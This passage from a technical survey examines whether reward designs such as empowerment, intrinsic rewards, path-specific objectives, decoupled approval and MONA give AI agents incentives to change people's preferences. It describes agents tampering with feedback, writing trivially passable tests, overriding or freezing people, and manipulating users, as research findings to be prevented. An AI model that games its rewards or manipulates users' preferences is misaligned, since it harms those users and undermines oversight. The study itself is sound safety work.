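The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random. If nothing else in the world is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that skill discovery can be read as maximizing the empowerment of an agent whose available actions are its skills.

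Suppose a robot without arms is in a hall with three closed doors, each leading to a room. It can reach only one place, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. An owner who finds the robot irritating will leave the doors shut. But an owner who enjoys its company will open any door it rolls up to, so it can reach four places and its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore gain by making its owner fond of it.

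### The premise that restores a no-incentive claim

All three kinds of reward are safe in the no-incentive sense if nothing the reward depends on is affected by anyone's preferences. Changing those preferences then can't change the reward, and the missing-path theorem applies. Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated robots meet this condition because their world contains no people.

Removing people from the reward's inputs isn't enough to meet this condition in a real house. Designers could blur every face in the camera image, or compute the reward from only the robot's own coordinates, and the reward could still depend on people's feelings. The coordinates of the robot in the hall depend on which doors are open, the doors depend on its owner, and what she does depends on how she feels about the robot. A drone rewarded for flying over new ground has the same problem if somebody has to feel like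 charging its battery.

Engineers can make the premise true by cutting any link in the path. If the doors open on a timer, for instance, the owner's feelings no longer affect where the robot can go. But a robot that shares a house with people usually depends on them in so many ways that cutting every such link would mean isolating it.

### Rewarding an agent for a person's options

Some researchers put people back into the reward but leave out their goals. They reward an assistant for increasing how much a *person* can do, in the hope that this will help her whatever she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

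$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much empowerment counts.

In the first experiment, heavy blocks surround a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. An assistant that inferred the goal from a short list succeeded every time if the true goal was on the list, but only 55% of the time if it wasn't. It usually failed by putting a block on top of the goal. An assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded, though the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference worked.

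Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 real people, who shared the controls with a program in Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players landed 33% of the time when the program's reward included empowerment, compared with 17% when it did not. For speed, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with the variance of the lander's final positions in ten simulated flights with random actions. The program learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. When they gave empowerment too much weight, however, the program overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have left the craft with no options.

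In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a helper for the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, can reach. In a game where two agents must cooperate to pick apples, a helper trained this way did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, where helpers protect a leader from pursuers, helpers trained this way did better than those given the leader's reward, perhaps because the leader's options give feedback at every step, while the leader is rarely caught.

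Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper could also fail in much the same way as the hovering copilot. When it looked only a few steps ahead, it blocked the entrance to a dead end that held the apple the leader wanted, because there are few places to go from a dead end. The leader's policy was frozen before the helper was trained, so the helper couldn't change what the leader wanted. With a real person, the helper might have kept her out just as well by persuading her that she doesn't like apples.

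### What a person could do and what she actually does

Du and colleagues' definition of empowerment takes a maximum over everything the person could do, so her preferences don't directly enter the calculation. Someone in a hall with four open doors has an empowerment of 2 bits one step ahead, even if she always walks into the kitchen.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use what they call effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

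$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The person follows policy $\pi_H$ and the assistant follows $\pi_R$. The person's action at time $t$ is $a_t^H$, and $s^+$ is a state at a random later time. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant steps count for less. This version is easier to estimate because a program can learn it from what people do and what happens next.

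However, it makes the reward depend directly on preferences. If the person in the hall is equally likely to take any of the four doors, her action gives 2 bits of information about where she will be next. If she takes the kitchen door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it gives only 0.24 bits, because her choice is easy to predict. An assistant could therefore raise its reward from 0.24 to 2 bits by making her indifferent among the four rooms, without changing the house or making her better off.

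One of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures, immediate choice, has the same property. It is the entropy of the leader's own policy, $H(\pi_L(a \mid s))$, so it is highest when the leader is completely undecided. They found that it tracked success well. In the apple game, immediate choice was 19% of its maximum with a randomly acting partner, when the leader earned almost nothing, and 55% with a cooperative partner, when the leader earned a lot. But the leader's policy was fixed, so this is weak evidence about a helper that could make the leader less decided.

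Using the maximum removes the direct dependence on preferences but leaves an indirect one, because people's preferences affect where they go and what they can do there. Suppose the person in the hall spends 80% of her time in a reading nook, where she has no options and her empowerment is 0 bits, and the rest in the hall, where it is 2 bits. Her average empowerment is 0.4 bits. If the assistant discouraged her from reading so that she always stayed in the hall, the average would rise to 2 bits.

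Myers and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason. An assistant that could change the couple's wishes could also preserve their choice of holidays by making them stop wanting a child.

An assistant that optimizes only for the present step would have no incentive to influence where the person goes later. But when Myers and colleagues trained their assistant this way, by setting $\gamma$ to 0 during policy learning, it performed much worse than the usual version. Much of these assistants' usefulness comes from planning for the options people will have later.

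### A theorem linking empowerment to reward

The case for effective empowerment rests partly on a theorem. Myers and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H).$$

The left-hand side is the square root of the person's effective empowerment. On the right, $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that people achieve alongside the assistant, averaged over a distribution of possible goals. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value to her, so $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. The constant $e$ is about 2.72.

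Rearranging the inequality shows that $\mathcal{J}$ is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. With an empowerment of 1 (in units based on natural logarithms), a person achieves an average reward of at least 0.91 if $\beta = 3$, and at least 0.27 if $\beta = 10$. For a given amount of empowerment, the guaranteed average reward is therefore lower for people who act more rationally.

The theorem has two main assumptions. Skill coverage means that the person's reward function is drawn uniformly from a set in which no state is more likely to be valuable than any other. Ergodicity means that, given unlimited time, the person can reach every state.

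The proof starts from the fact that where the person is today stops mattering over a very long horizon. Her action today gives us information about the distant future only because it reveals what she wants, which determines where she will tend to be. So her actions can't reveal more about the distant future than they reveal about her reward function. And they can reveal a lot about her reward function only if she is pursuing it effectively, which means her reward is high.

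This argument assumes that the person's reward function is drawn once and never changes. Suppose instead that her goals can change. At first she barely cares which of two rooms she is in, with $\beta = 0.1$, and picks one more or less at random. The assistant then makes her like that room so much that she never leaves it. Her first choice now determines her whole future, so it carries 1 bit of information about that future, or 0.69 in the theorem's units. The square root of that is 0.83, but the right-hand side of the inequality can't exceed $0.1/e$, or about 0.04, because $\mathcal{J}$ is at most 1.

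The inequality fails because the person's action affects the distant future by changing what she will want, as well as by revealing what she already wants. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose premises exclude such changes, but it means we can't rely on the theorem when an assistant can cause them. In the example, her actions have an enormous effect on her future, but she never asked for the result.

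We could try to repair the theorem by including the person's preferences in the state. Ergodicity would then require that she can always return to any preference she once had, which rules out permanent changes like the one in the news app. Skill coverage would require her to be as likely to value one set of future preferences as another, which is implausible for someone who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist.

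Even with fixed goals, skill coverage is a strong assumption, since most people would rather be in a warm kitchen than a flooded cellar. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of goals would need a correction term that gives more weight to the states people are more likely to want. Adding that term would put information about preferences back into the reward.

The experiments don't test goals that change. In Overcooked, a cooking game, Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a program trained to imitate human players. In one cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' variance measure. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself. These are good results for a method that never learns the partner's goal, but Myers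 and colleagues say that real people may behave differently from the simulated partner.

### People the agent isn't trying to help

Most homes and hospitals contain more than one person. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander to grid worlds in which an assistant helps a user. They say that the assistant disempowers the bystander if her empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. In a later version of the paper, they generated 400 layouts at random, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained assistants with two different objectives. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of layouts:

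| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant was not rewarded for harming anyone. In some layouts, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal. In others, it left the bystander trapped because freeing her would not have helped the user.

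The 96% figure is for the assistant that infers the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it removes by freezing her. The assistant that maximizes empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gains less from freezing her. Maximizing empowerment was therefore less harmful than inferring the user's goal when the assistant was powerful, but it still harmed the bystander in about a quarter of the layouts.

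Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased her empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect. But the user achieved less. This method also requires designers to choose how much each person counts and to know what actions every bystander can take.

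The simulated people in these experiments planned their routes to fixed goals, so the assistant could affect only what they were able to do. If it could also affect what they wanted, it would have another way to keep the bystander out of the user's path. Myers and colleagues' theorem does not protect the bystander, because it concerns only the reward of the person being helped. A proof about unintended influence would have to cover everyone the agent can affect.

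### Language models with internal rewards

The unsupervised methods that engineers now use on language models compute the reward from the model's own output. In the majority-vote method described earlier, an answer earns 1 if it matches the model's most common answer to the same question. Another method rewards self-certainty, which is a measure of the model's confidence in each word it writes. For an answer $o$ of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) to a question $q$, it is

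$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big).$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. The reward is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

In ordinary training of this kind, the questions come from a fixed file and no person reads the answers, so the model cannot affect its reward by influencing anyone's preferences. This makes it easy to prove that the model has no incentive to influence preferences during training, whichever of the two rewards the engineers use.

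The claim shows that the model was never rewarded for influencing anyone during training. It shows very little about how the model will affect users after release, because what the model learned without people may still affect them, and its behaviour may change after training.

The claim can also become false if the company keeps training the model on live conversations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50% of the model's attempts agree with the majority answer on a question about politics and 95% on a question about arithmetic. If its first reply makes a user bored with politics and she asks for help with arithmetic instead, the expected reward for its second reply rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If the training method gives the first reply credit for the second reward, training rewards the model for changing her interests. Scoring each reply separately would remove that credit.

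A model's confidence can also help choose training data for an assistant. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) take programs that people have already written, cut each one off at a random point, and use a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code is. The assistant then learns to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the product is 0.65 after three tokens and 0.26 after four, so the assistant learns to write three and stop. The aim is for the assistant to do the routine typing and leave the next real decision to the person.

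Ellis and colleagues asked 18 programmers to compare this assistant with a strong alternative, and 78% preferred it. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The method is imitation of selected examples rather than reinforcement learning, but it has the same advantage for a proof, since nobody reacts to the assistant while it trains. The results show that people liked using the assistant, but not whether it leaves their habits and tastes alone. For example, a programmer who accepts the most predictable code all day may start writing more predictable code herself.

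### Whether such agents learn what people want

An agent whose reward depends on what people do has a reason to predict their behavior, and may therefore learn something about their preferences even though nobody trained it to. Small experiments have given mixed results. In one simulated grid, an agent collected apples, and a simulated person switched on an electric fence if it took too many. A program that read the agent's internal activations could tell whether the person was satisfied more accurately than one that read the state of the grid, scoring 0.93 against 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a larger team that included the original experimenter repeated the test, the scores were closer, at 0.91 and 0.89, and in a version of the shooting game Doom the advantage disappeared.

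In the apple experiment, the person's preference affected the agent's reward through the fence, so tracking that preference was useful to the agent. The same knowledge would help an agent avoid upsetting people or change how many apples they would tolerate. Finding that an agent represents people's preferences therefore doesn't tell us whether it gains by influencing them.

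## Training an agent to ignore its effect on preferences

A household robot's reward can depend on its owner's preferences in so many ways that engineers can't remove every dependency. They can instead leave the dependencies in place and ignore them when calculating the score for the robot's actions, so that the robot gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing what its owner wants. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, develops this idea.

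They split the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$, such as a reader's preferences, and a robust part $S$, which is everything else. Deliberate action can easily harm a delicate state, and a good reward for one is hard to write. People may disagree about which values of the state are better, as with political views. The law may forbid aiming at any particular value, as with a share price. Or the delicate state may be the mechanism that delivers the reward, and once the agent has tampered with that mechanism, the reward may no longer penalize tampering.

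### Scoring actions with substituted preferences

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a default action $\bar a$ for the present step and a policy $\pi$ for later steps, normally the one the agent expects to follow.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would evolve after the default action. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. For each candidate action $a$, work out the total reward if everything else responded to $a$ but the delicate state took the values $Z_{\bar a}$.
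4. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest score.

This score is called a path-specific objective, because it counts an action's effects only along chosen paths in the causal diagram.

A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a forum post about this kind of substitution, gives an example. An app lines up five posts, and the reader leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks on any cat post with a probability of 50%. She clicks on a first panda post with a probability of only 40%, but doing so makes her love pandas, and she then clicks on every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are:

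| Posts | Actual reader | Reader whose opinion of pandas can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent with a path-specific objective uses the last column, so it shows cats.

### Where the substituted preferences come from

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate the substituted values:

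| Baseline | Preferences used for scoring | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that would develop under a trusted default policy | A simulator of the whole system |
| State | Those predicted by a rule for how preferences usually change | Knowledge of how they change without the agent |
| Fixed | The current ones | A record of them, and reason to expect little change |

For a video app with a thirteen-year-old user, a fixed baseline would score a year of videos as if her tastes stayed the same. A state baseline could use a survey of how tastes change between thirteen and fourteen, but would miss anything specific to her. A policy baseline would simulate her tastes over the year as if the app used, say, a chronological feed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a simulator that can predict how her tastes would change.

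Even current preferences may be hard to learn. The comment with the panda example points out that an app can't accurately infer one user's opinions from her clicks alone. If it pools many users' clicks, it becomes hard to separate their original opinions from the ones the app gave them.

Whichever baseline the designers choose, the substituted values must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. For example, if the company keeps using data from the app's own users to refit its rule for how tastes change, the incentive to influence those tastes can return, as it did when a routine update refitted the recommender's fixed user model.

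### Proposition 1 and its proof

In the general diagram, each action affects the next robust state and the next delicate state. The two kinds of state affect each other from one step to the next, and both affect the reward. Proposition 1 concerns a reduced diagram $G'$, which omits the arrows from actions to $Z$ and from $S$ to $Z$, starting at the present step. It states that $G'$ admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, and that the path-specific objective equals

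$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

up to a constant. This is the total reward when the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, with $Z$ held at the values it would have had under $\bar a$.

The agent has no incentive to influence $Z$, by the missing-path theorem, because no path in $G'$ leads from the action to $Z$. Omitting only the direct arrow from actions to $Z$ would not be enough, because an app could still change a reader's tastes through $S$, for example by getting her to follow new accounts.

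The formula follows from Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect. Wherever an arrow is missing from $G'$, the variable it pointed to receives the value the arrow would have carried under the default action $\bar a$. The delicate state therefore evolves as it would after $\bar a$, and everything that depends on it, including later rewards, is computed from $Z_{\bar a}$. The effect of $a$ is the resulting total minus the total for $\bar a$. The total for $\bar a$ is the same for every candidate action, so dropping it doesn't change their ranking.

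The proposition holds however strongly actions affect preferences. It rules out an incentive to change $Z$, but the agent can still change $Z$ as a side effect, because the omitted arrows still exist in the world. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome, in a formal sense, only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. In that sense, an agent that is optimal for a path-specific objective doesn't intend to change anyone's preferences.

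### Barging someone into a river

In the paper's main example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is always open but slow. A person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river to get past. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
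| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, then takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent uses the fixed baseline, so it is scored as if the person stayed on the path. The short way therefore earns nothing, and the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If barging carried a penalty of 11, the standard agent's behaviour would earn −1, while the path-specific agent would still earn 1.

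An agent that acts at random 10% of the time sometimes barges by accident. At its next decision, the person is already in the river, so the fixed baseline puts them there too. The short way then scores 10, and the agent takes it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt report an average reward of 1.43 for this agent, or 0.9 with the penalty included. They argue that this flexibility is often desirable, since the agent responds to changes without deliberately causing them.

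But the agent would also have no reason to pull the person out, because the objective ignores good effects on the delicate state as well as bad ones. Similarly, a news app that accidentally hooked a reader on outrage articles would keep showing them to her.

The payoffs in the table don't even rule out deliberate barging. With the person fixed on the path, barging counts as a wasted move, so barging and then taking the long way scores 0 + 1 = 1, the same as taking the long way immediately. If the agent broke this tie by barging, it would then see the person in the river and take the short way, as the standard agent does. Any small penalty for delay would make the agent take the long way immediately, but a small reward for barging would make it barge.

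### What experiments can't reveal

To use the method on real people, designers have to estimate the substituted score. For a single step, they can combine the results of two sets of experiments, one on how preferences develop after the default action and the other on how everything else responds to the candidate action. This usually fails over several steps.

In a made-up example, a fitness app can send message A or its default, message B. Each message persuades half of the app's users to join a running club. Everyone who joins comes to love running, and nobody else does. The app earns 1 point for each user who is in the club and loves running. It also earns 0.2 points from a sponsor for each message A it sends.

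The love of running is delicate and club membership is robust. To score message A, the designers combine each user's membership after message A with the love of running she would have had after message B. A user therefore earns the app its point only if both messages would have made her join, so the score depends on how many such users there are.

| Who joins | Would join after either message | Score of A | Score of B |
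|---|---|---|---|
| The same people either way | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated halves | 25% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Opposite halves | 0% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The path-specific agent should send A in the first case and B in the other two. But every experiment would give the same results in all three cases, because half of the users who receive A join, and so do half of those who receive B, and nobody can observe what a user would have done if she had received the other message.

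Statisticians call a variable like club membership a recanting witness, because the calculation must give it one value on one path and a different value on another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in a causal diagram without hidden variables, the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness. (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* states this criterion with a stray "not", which reverses it.) According to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), a recanting witness remains a problem even if every variable's background factors are independent of the others'.

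Designers can fill the gap with an assumption. For example, assuming that a user's response to one message is unrelated to her response to the other gives the middle row. A simulator also fills the gap, because a programmer can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers. But the programmer could write a different simulator for each row, and all three would fit the data, so the answer would depend on a choice the programmer couldn't check.

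Recent work in statistics hasn't removed this difficulty. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes such effects as generally impossible to identify without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxy variables to estimate a related effect, even when some common causes are unmeasured. For the fitness app, that effect would be the points message A earns because its wording changes the love of running directly, not through the club. Calculating it needs only one value for membership, which avoids the difficulty. But subtracting it from the app's total score would leave in the effect of the path from the message through the club to the love of running, so an agent trained on that score would still have an incentive to influence the love of running through the club.

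### Decoupled approval

Some earlier proposals avoid estimating $Z_{\bar a}$ explicitly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) studies agents that can interfere with the feedback they train on. A supervisor scores actions for their overall desirability, including their later consequences, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

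Suppose helping earns an approval of 1, while pressing a certain button earns 0 but adds 5 to the next score the agent records. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it records 1 for helping and 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose it uses decoupled approval and presses the button half the time. The average recorded score is then 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for questions about helping and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for questions about pressing the button, so the agent learns to help.

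Write $k$ for the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's true approval and $c_{s'}$ for the amount that tampering adds. Uesato and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction that changes the policy to make $k$ more likely. Its average over the policy's choices is zero, and $c_{s'}$ is independent of $k$, so the term with $c_{s'}$ averages to zero. The average training update is therefore the same as without tampering. Unlike most results about incentives, this one covers the learning process as well as the optimal policy.

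The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. Influence on preferences will often violate this assumption. If an assistant's flattery makes a user fond of flattery, it raises her approval of flattery but not of other behavior. Suppose she scores helping 1 and flattery 0, but being flattered raises her score for flattery to 5. If the assistant flatters her with probability $p$, its questions about flattery receive an average score of $5p$, compared with 1 for questions about helping. Training then reduces flattery if $p$ is below 20% and increases it if $p$ is above 20%.

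Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
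| Feedback the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from learning from approval one step at a time, and decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that couldn't alter its feedback. A program supplied the approval, so the test doesn't show how the method would work with a supervisor whose preferences can change.

### Other proposals as special cases

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own, with a fresh draw. They also cover several proposals from earlier sections:

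| Proposal | Value it substitutes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Feedback on a separate draw from the same policy | Tampering affects all answers equally, and approval is far-sighted |
| Counterfactual rewards | The reward function learned under a default policy | The reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world |
| Frozen user model | The user's original preferences | Those preferences remain a good guide |

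All of them also assume stability, meaning actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. *Human Control* (2023) describes another special case, for agents that people may want to shut down. The agent prepares for a shutdown instruction but plans as if its actions couldn't affect how likely that instruction is.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent, related method that does not substitute preferences. It trains an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that action will be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, but MONA did not.

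Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current step's state, reward and approval, but nothing later. It therefore gains nothing by giving someone preferences that would increase its reward next week. However, it can still gain by manipulating the overseer's judgement of the current step, and they say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. The forecast also has to ignore what actually happens after the action, or multi-step exploits can return. The agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems.

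### Using the method with intrinsic rewards

Proposition 1 doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so designers can apply it to rewards that need no labels. For example, the robot with two parking skills had an incentive to change its owner's taste in lamps. Without the robot's influence, she would always choose blue. If the designers score both skills as if she still had that preference, the lamp is blue under both, and its color can't help identify the skill. The robot can then earn at most the 0.19 bits available from parking, and it gains nothing by making its owner like red.

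But the camera shows the lamp's actual colour. The designers have to know that the colour depends on the owner's taste, and work out what colour the lamp would have been if the agent hadn't influenced that taste. A novelty bonus would also have to be calculated from the room as its owner would have left it without that influence. So the method needs a model of the person, which the original reward didn't need.

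The designers also have to specify which variables count as her preferences. If they include her taste in lamps but forget her taste in curtains, the robot can use the curtains to signal its skill. Armstrong and Gorman describe a similar problem in a mobile game that matches a new player against someone with an expensive, flashy sword. The sword is no better than a cheaper one, but the new player loses, blames his own sword and buys the flashy one.

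Substituting the player's original ranking of the swords can remove the game's incentive to mislead him, but Armstrong and Gorman stress that the result depends on what else stays the same. The match also changes what he believes about the game. If the designers treat these beliefs as robust, including the false belief that flashy swords win, the game can still have an incentive to teach him that false belief.

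*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to deception by removing the paths that reward it. The paper tests this in two simple games, where the relevant paths are much easier to list than in a household.

Treating too many variables as delicate is also a problem. Another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post notes that each additional variable treated this way makes the agent worse at maximizing purchases, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same effect. If the household robot's designers treated everything in its owner's mind as delicate, the robot would have no reason to say "excuse me" when she was in its way, because its score would be calculated as if she hadn't heard it and had stayed where she was. Somebody therefore has to decide which of her reactions the robot may use, which Farquhar,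 Carey and Everitt call a complicated ethical decision.

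## Influence without any incentive, and limits on its size

An agent with a path-specific objective has no incentive to change people's preferences, but its actions may still change them. For example, a feed that scores posts by a gardener's original tastes may show her a funny video about golf, and she may take up golf. Showing that an agent lacks this incentive therefore protects people only if unintended influence rarely changes their preferences for the worse.

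### Stability

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it isn't, which takes only one example of ordinary behaviour that causes harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a proof of stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". If deliberate action can harm a state, then some sequence of actions harms it, and an agent could take the same actions for another reason. Suppose five particular posts, shown in order, would draw a reader into a cult. An agent that benefited from her joining would choose those posts, but an agent without that incentive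 might choose them because they are funny. Her preferences therefore can't be stable under every possible behaviour. The most anyone can show is that harmful sequences are rare for a given agent and group of people, and this requires observation.

How long the agent runs matters too. Someone who knows the code to a bicycle lock with 10,000 possible codes can open it at once, while a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. The lock is safe from a toddler who plays with it for a minute, but after 7,000 random guesses the chance that it has opened is about 50%.

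Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think it is reasonable to assume that a system is stable if engineers can isolate it, as with the program that computes a reward, or if it already withstands competing pressures. They suggest political preferences as an example of the second kind, because people hear arguments from many directions and can think critically about them.

### When harmful actions are also rewarding ones

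An agent that maximizes a reward may be led to the particular actions that change a person's preferences, even if it gains nothing from the change. Random behavior has no tendency to find those actions. For example, the content that most interests a reader, given her current views, may also radicalize her. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call effects of this kind incentivized side effects.

Influence without any incentive may occur in real systems. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Sharma and others in which users rated conversations that could move them towards false beliefs, or towards actions that conflict with their values, higher than those with a baseline helpful assistant. The ratings don't show that the conversations changed anyone. But an assistant trained on such ratings could learn to hold more of these conversations even if its designers had removed every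 reward for changing users' beliefs or actions.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a related problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*, where a delicate variable shares information with another variable that affects the reward. They change the weapons in their game so that a new player meets an opponent with either a longsword or a mace. The weapons are equally good, but the mace is more expensive. Seeing one in use teaches the player how to use it, and losing to the mace also makes him overrate it:

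| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | How he ranks the weapons | What he buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |

Suppose the designers treat the ranking as delicate and score each match as if the ranking hadn't changed. To score the mace match, the agent must predict what a player would buy if he had learned to use a mace but still ranked the weapons equally. No such player appears in the data. If the agent has learned that purchases depend on the ranking, it predicts that he will buy the longsword, and the method works. But the data are equally consistent with purchases depending on skill. If the agent has learned that instead, it predicts that he will buy the mace, so it keeps matching new players with mace-wielders, as it did before the redesign.

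With enough data, the agent may find a few players who fit the description, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then treat all players as if they were this artist.

In a comment on the post, one of the researchers who developed the theory of control incentives agreed that an agent without such an incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable shares information with the reward. A reply argued that shared information makes the problem worse than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. That seems right, since the puzzle-box argument relies on unmotivated behaviour being different from manipulation, and in the mace example they are the same.

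Another comment on the post points out a simpler limit. If every item available to a feed changes the reader's opinions, no method of choosing among those items will leave her opinions unchanged.

### A simulation without stability

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in a simulated recommender that David Krueger and others built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a small neural network recommends articles to a sample of users and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. All users become slightly more interested in whatever the network shows them.

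Each network learns to predict its current users' clicks, which gives it no reason to plan ahead. The incentive to change preferences comes from a second process, in which copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst every 10 steps. Networks that have made their users more predictable therefore tend to survive. To remove this incentive, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt calculated the selection scores using substituted preferences. They treated loyalty as robust, arguing that a service may fairly earn it with good recommendations.

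Across 100 random seeds of the simulation, all three ways of choosing the substituted preferences slowed the drift in what users liked. A simulated default policy did slightly better than the other two. The networks' accuracy and the growth of loyalty stayed about the same. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when a program chose articles at random.

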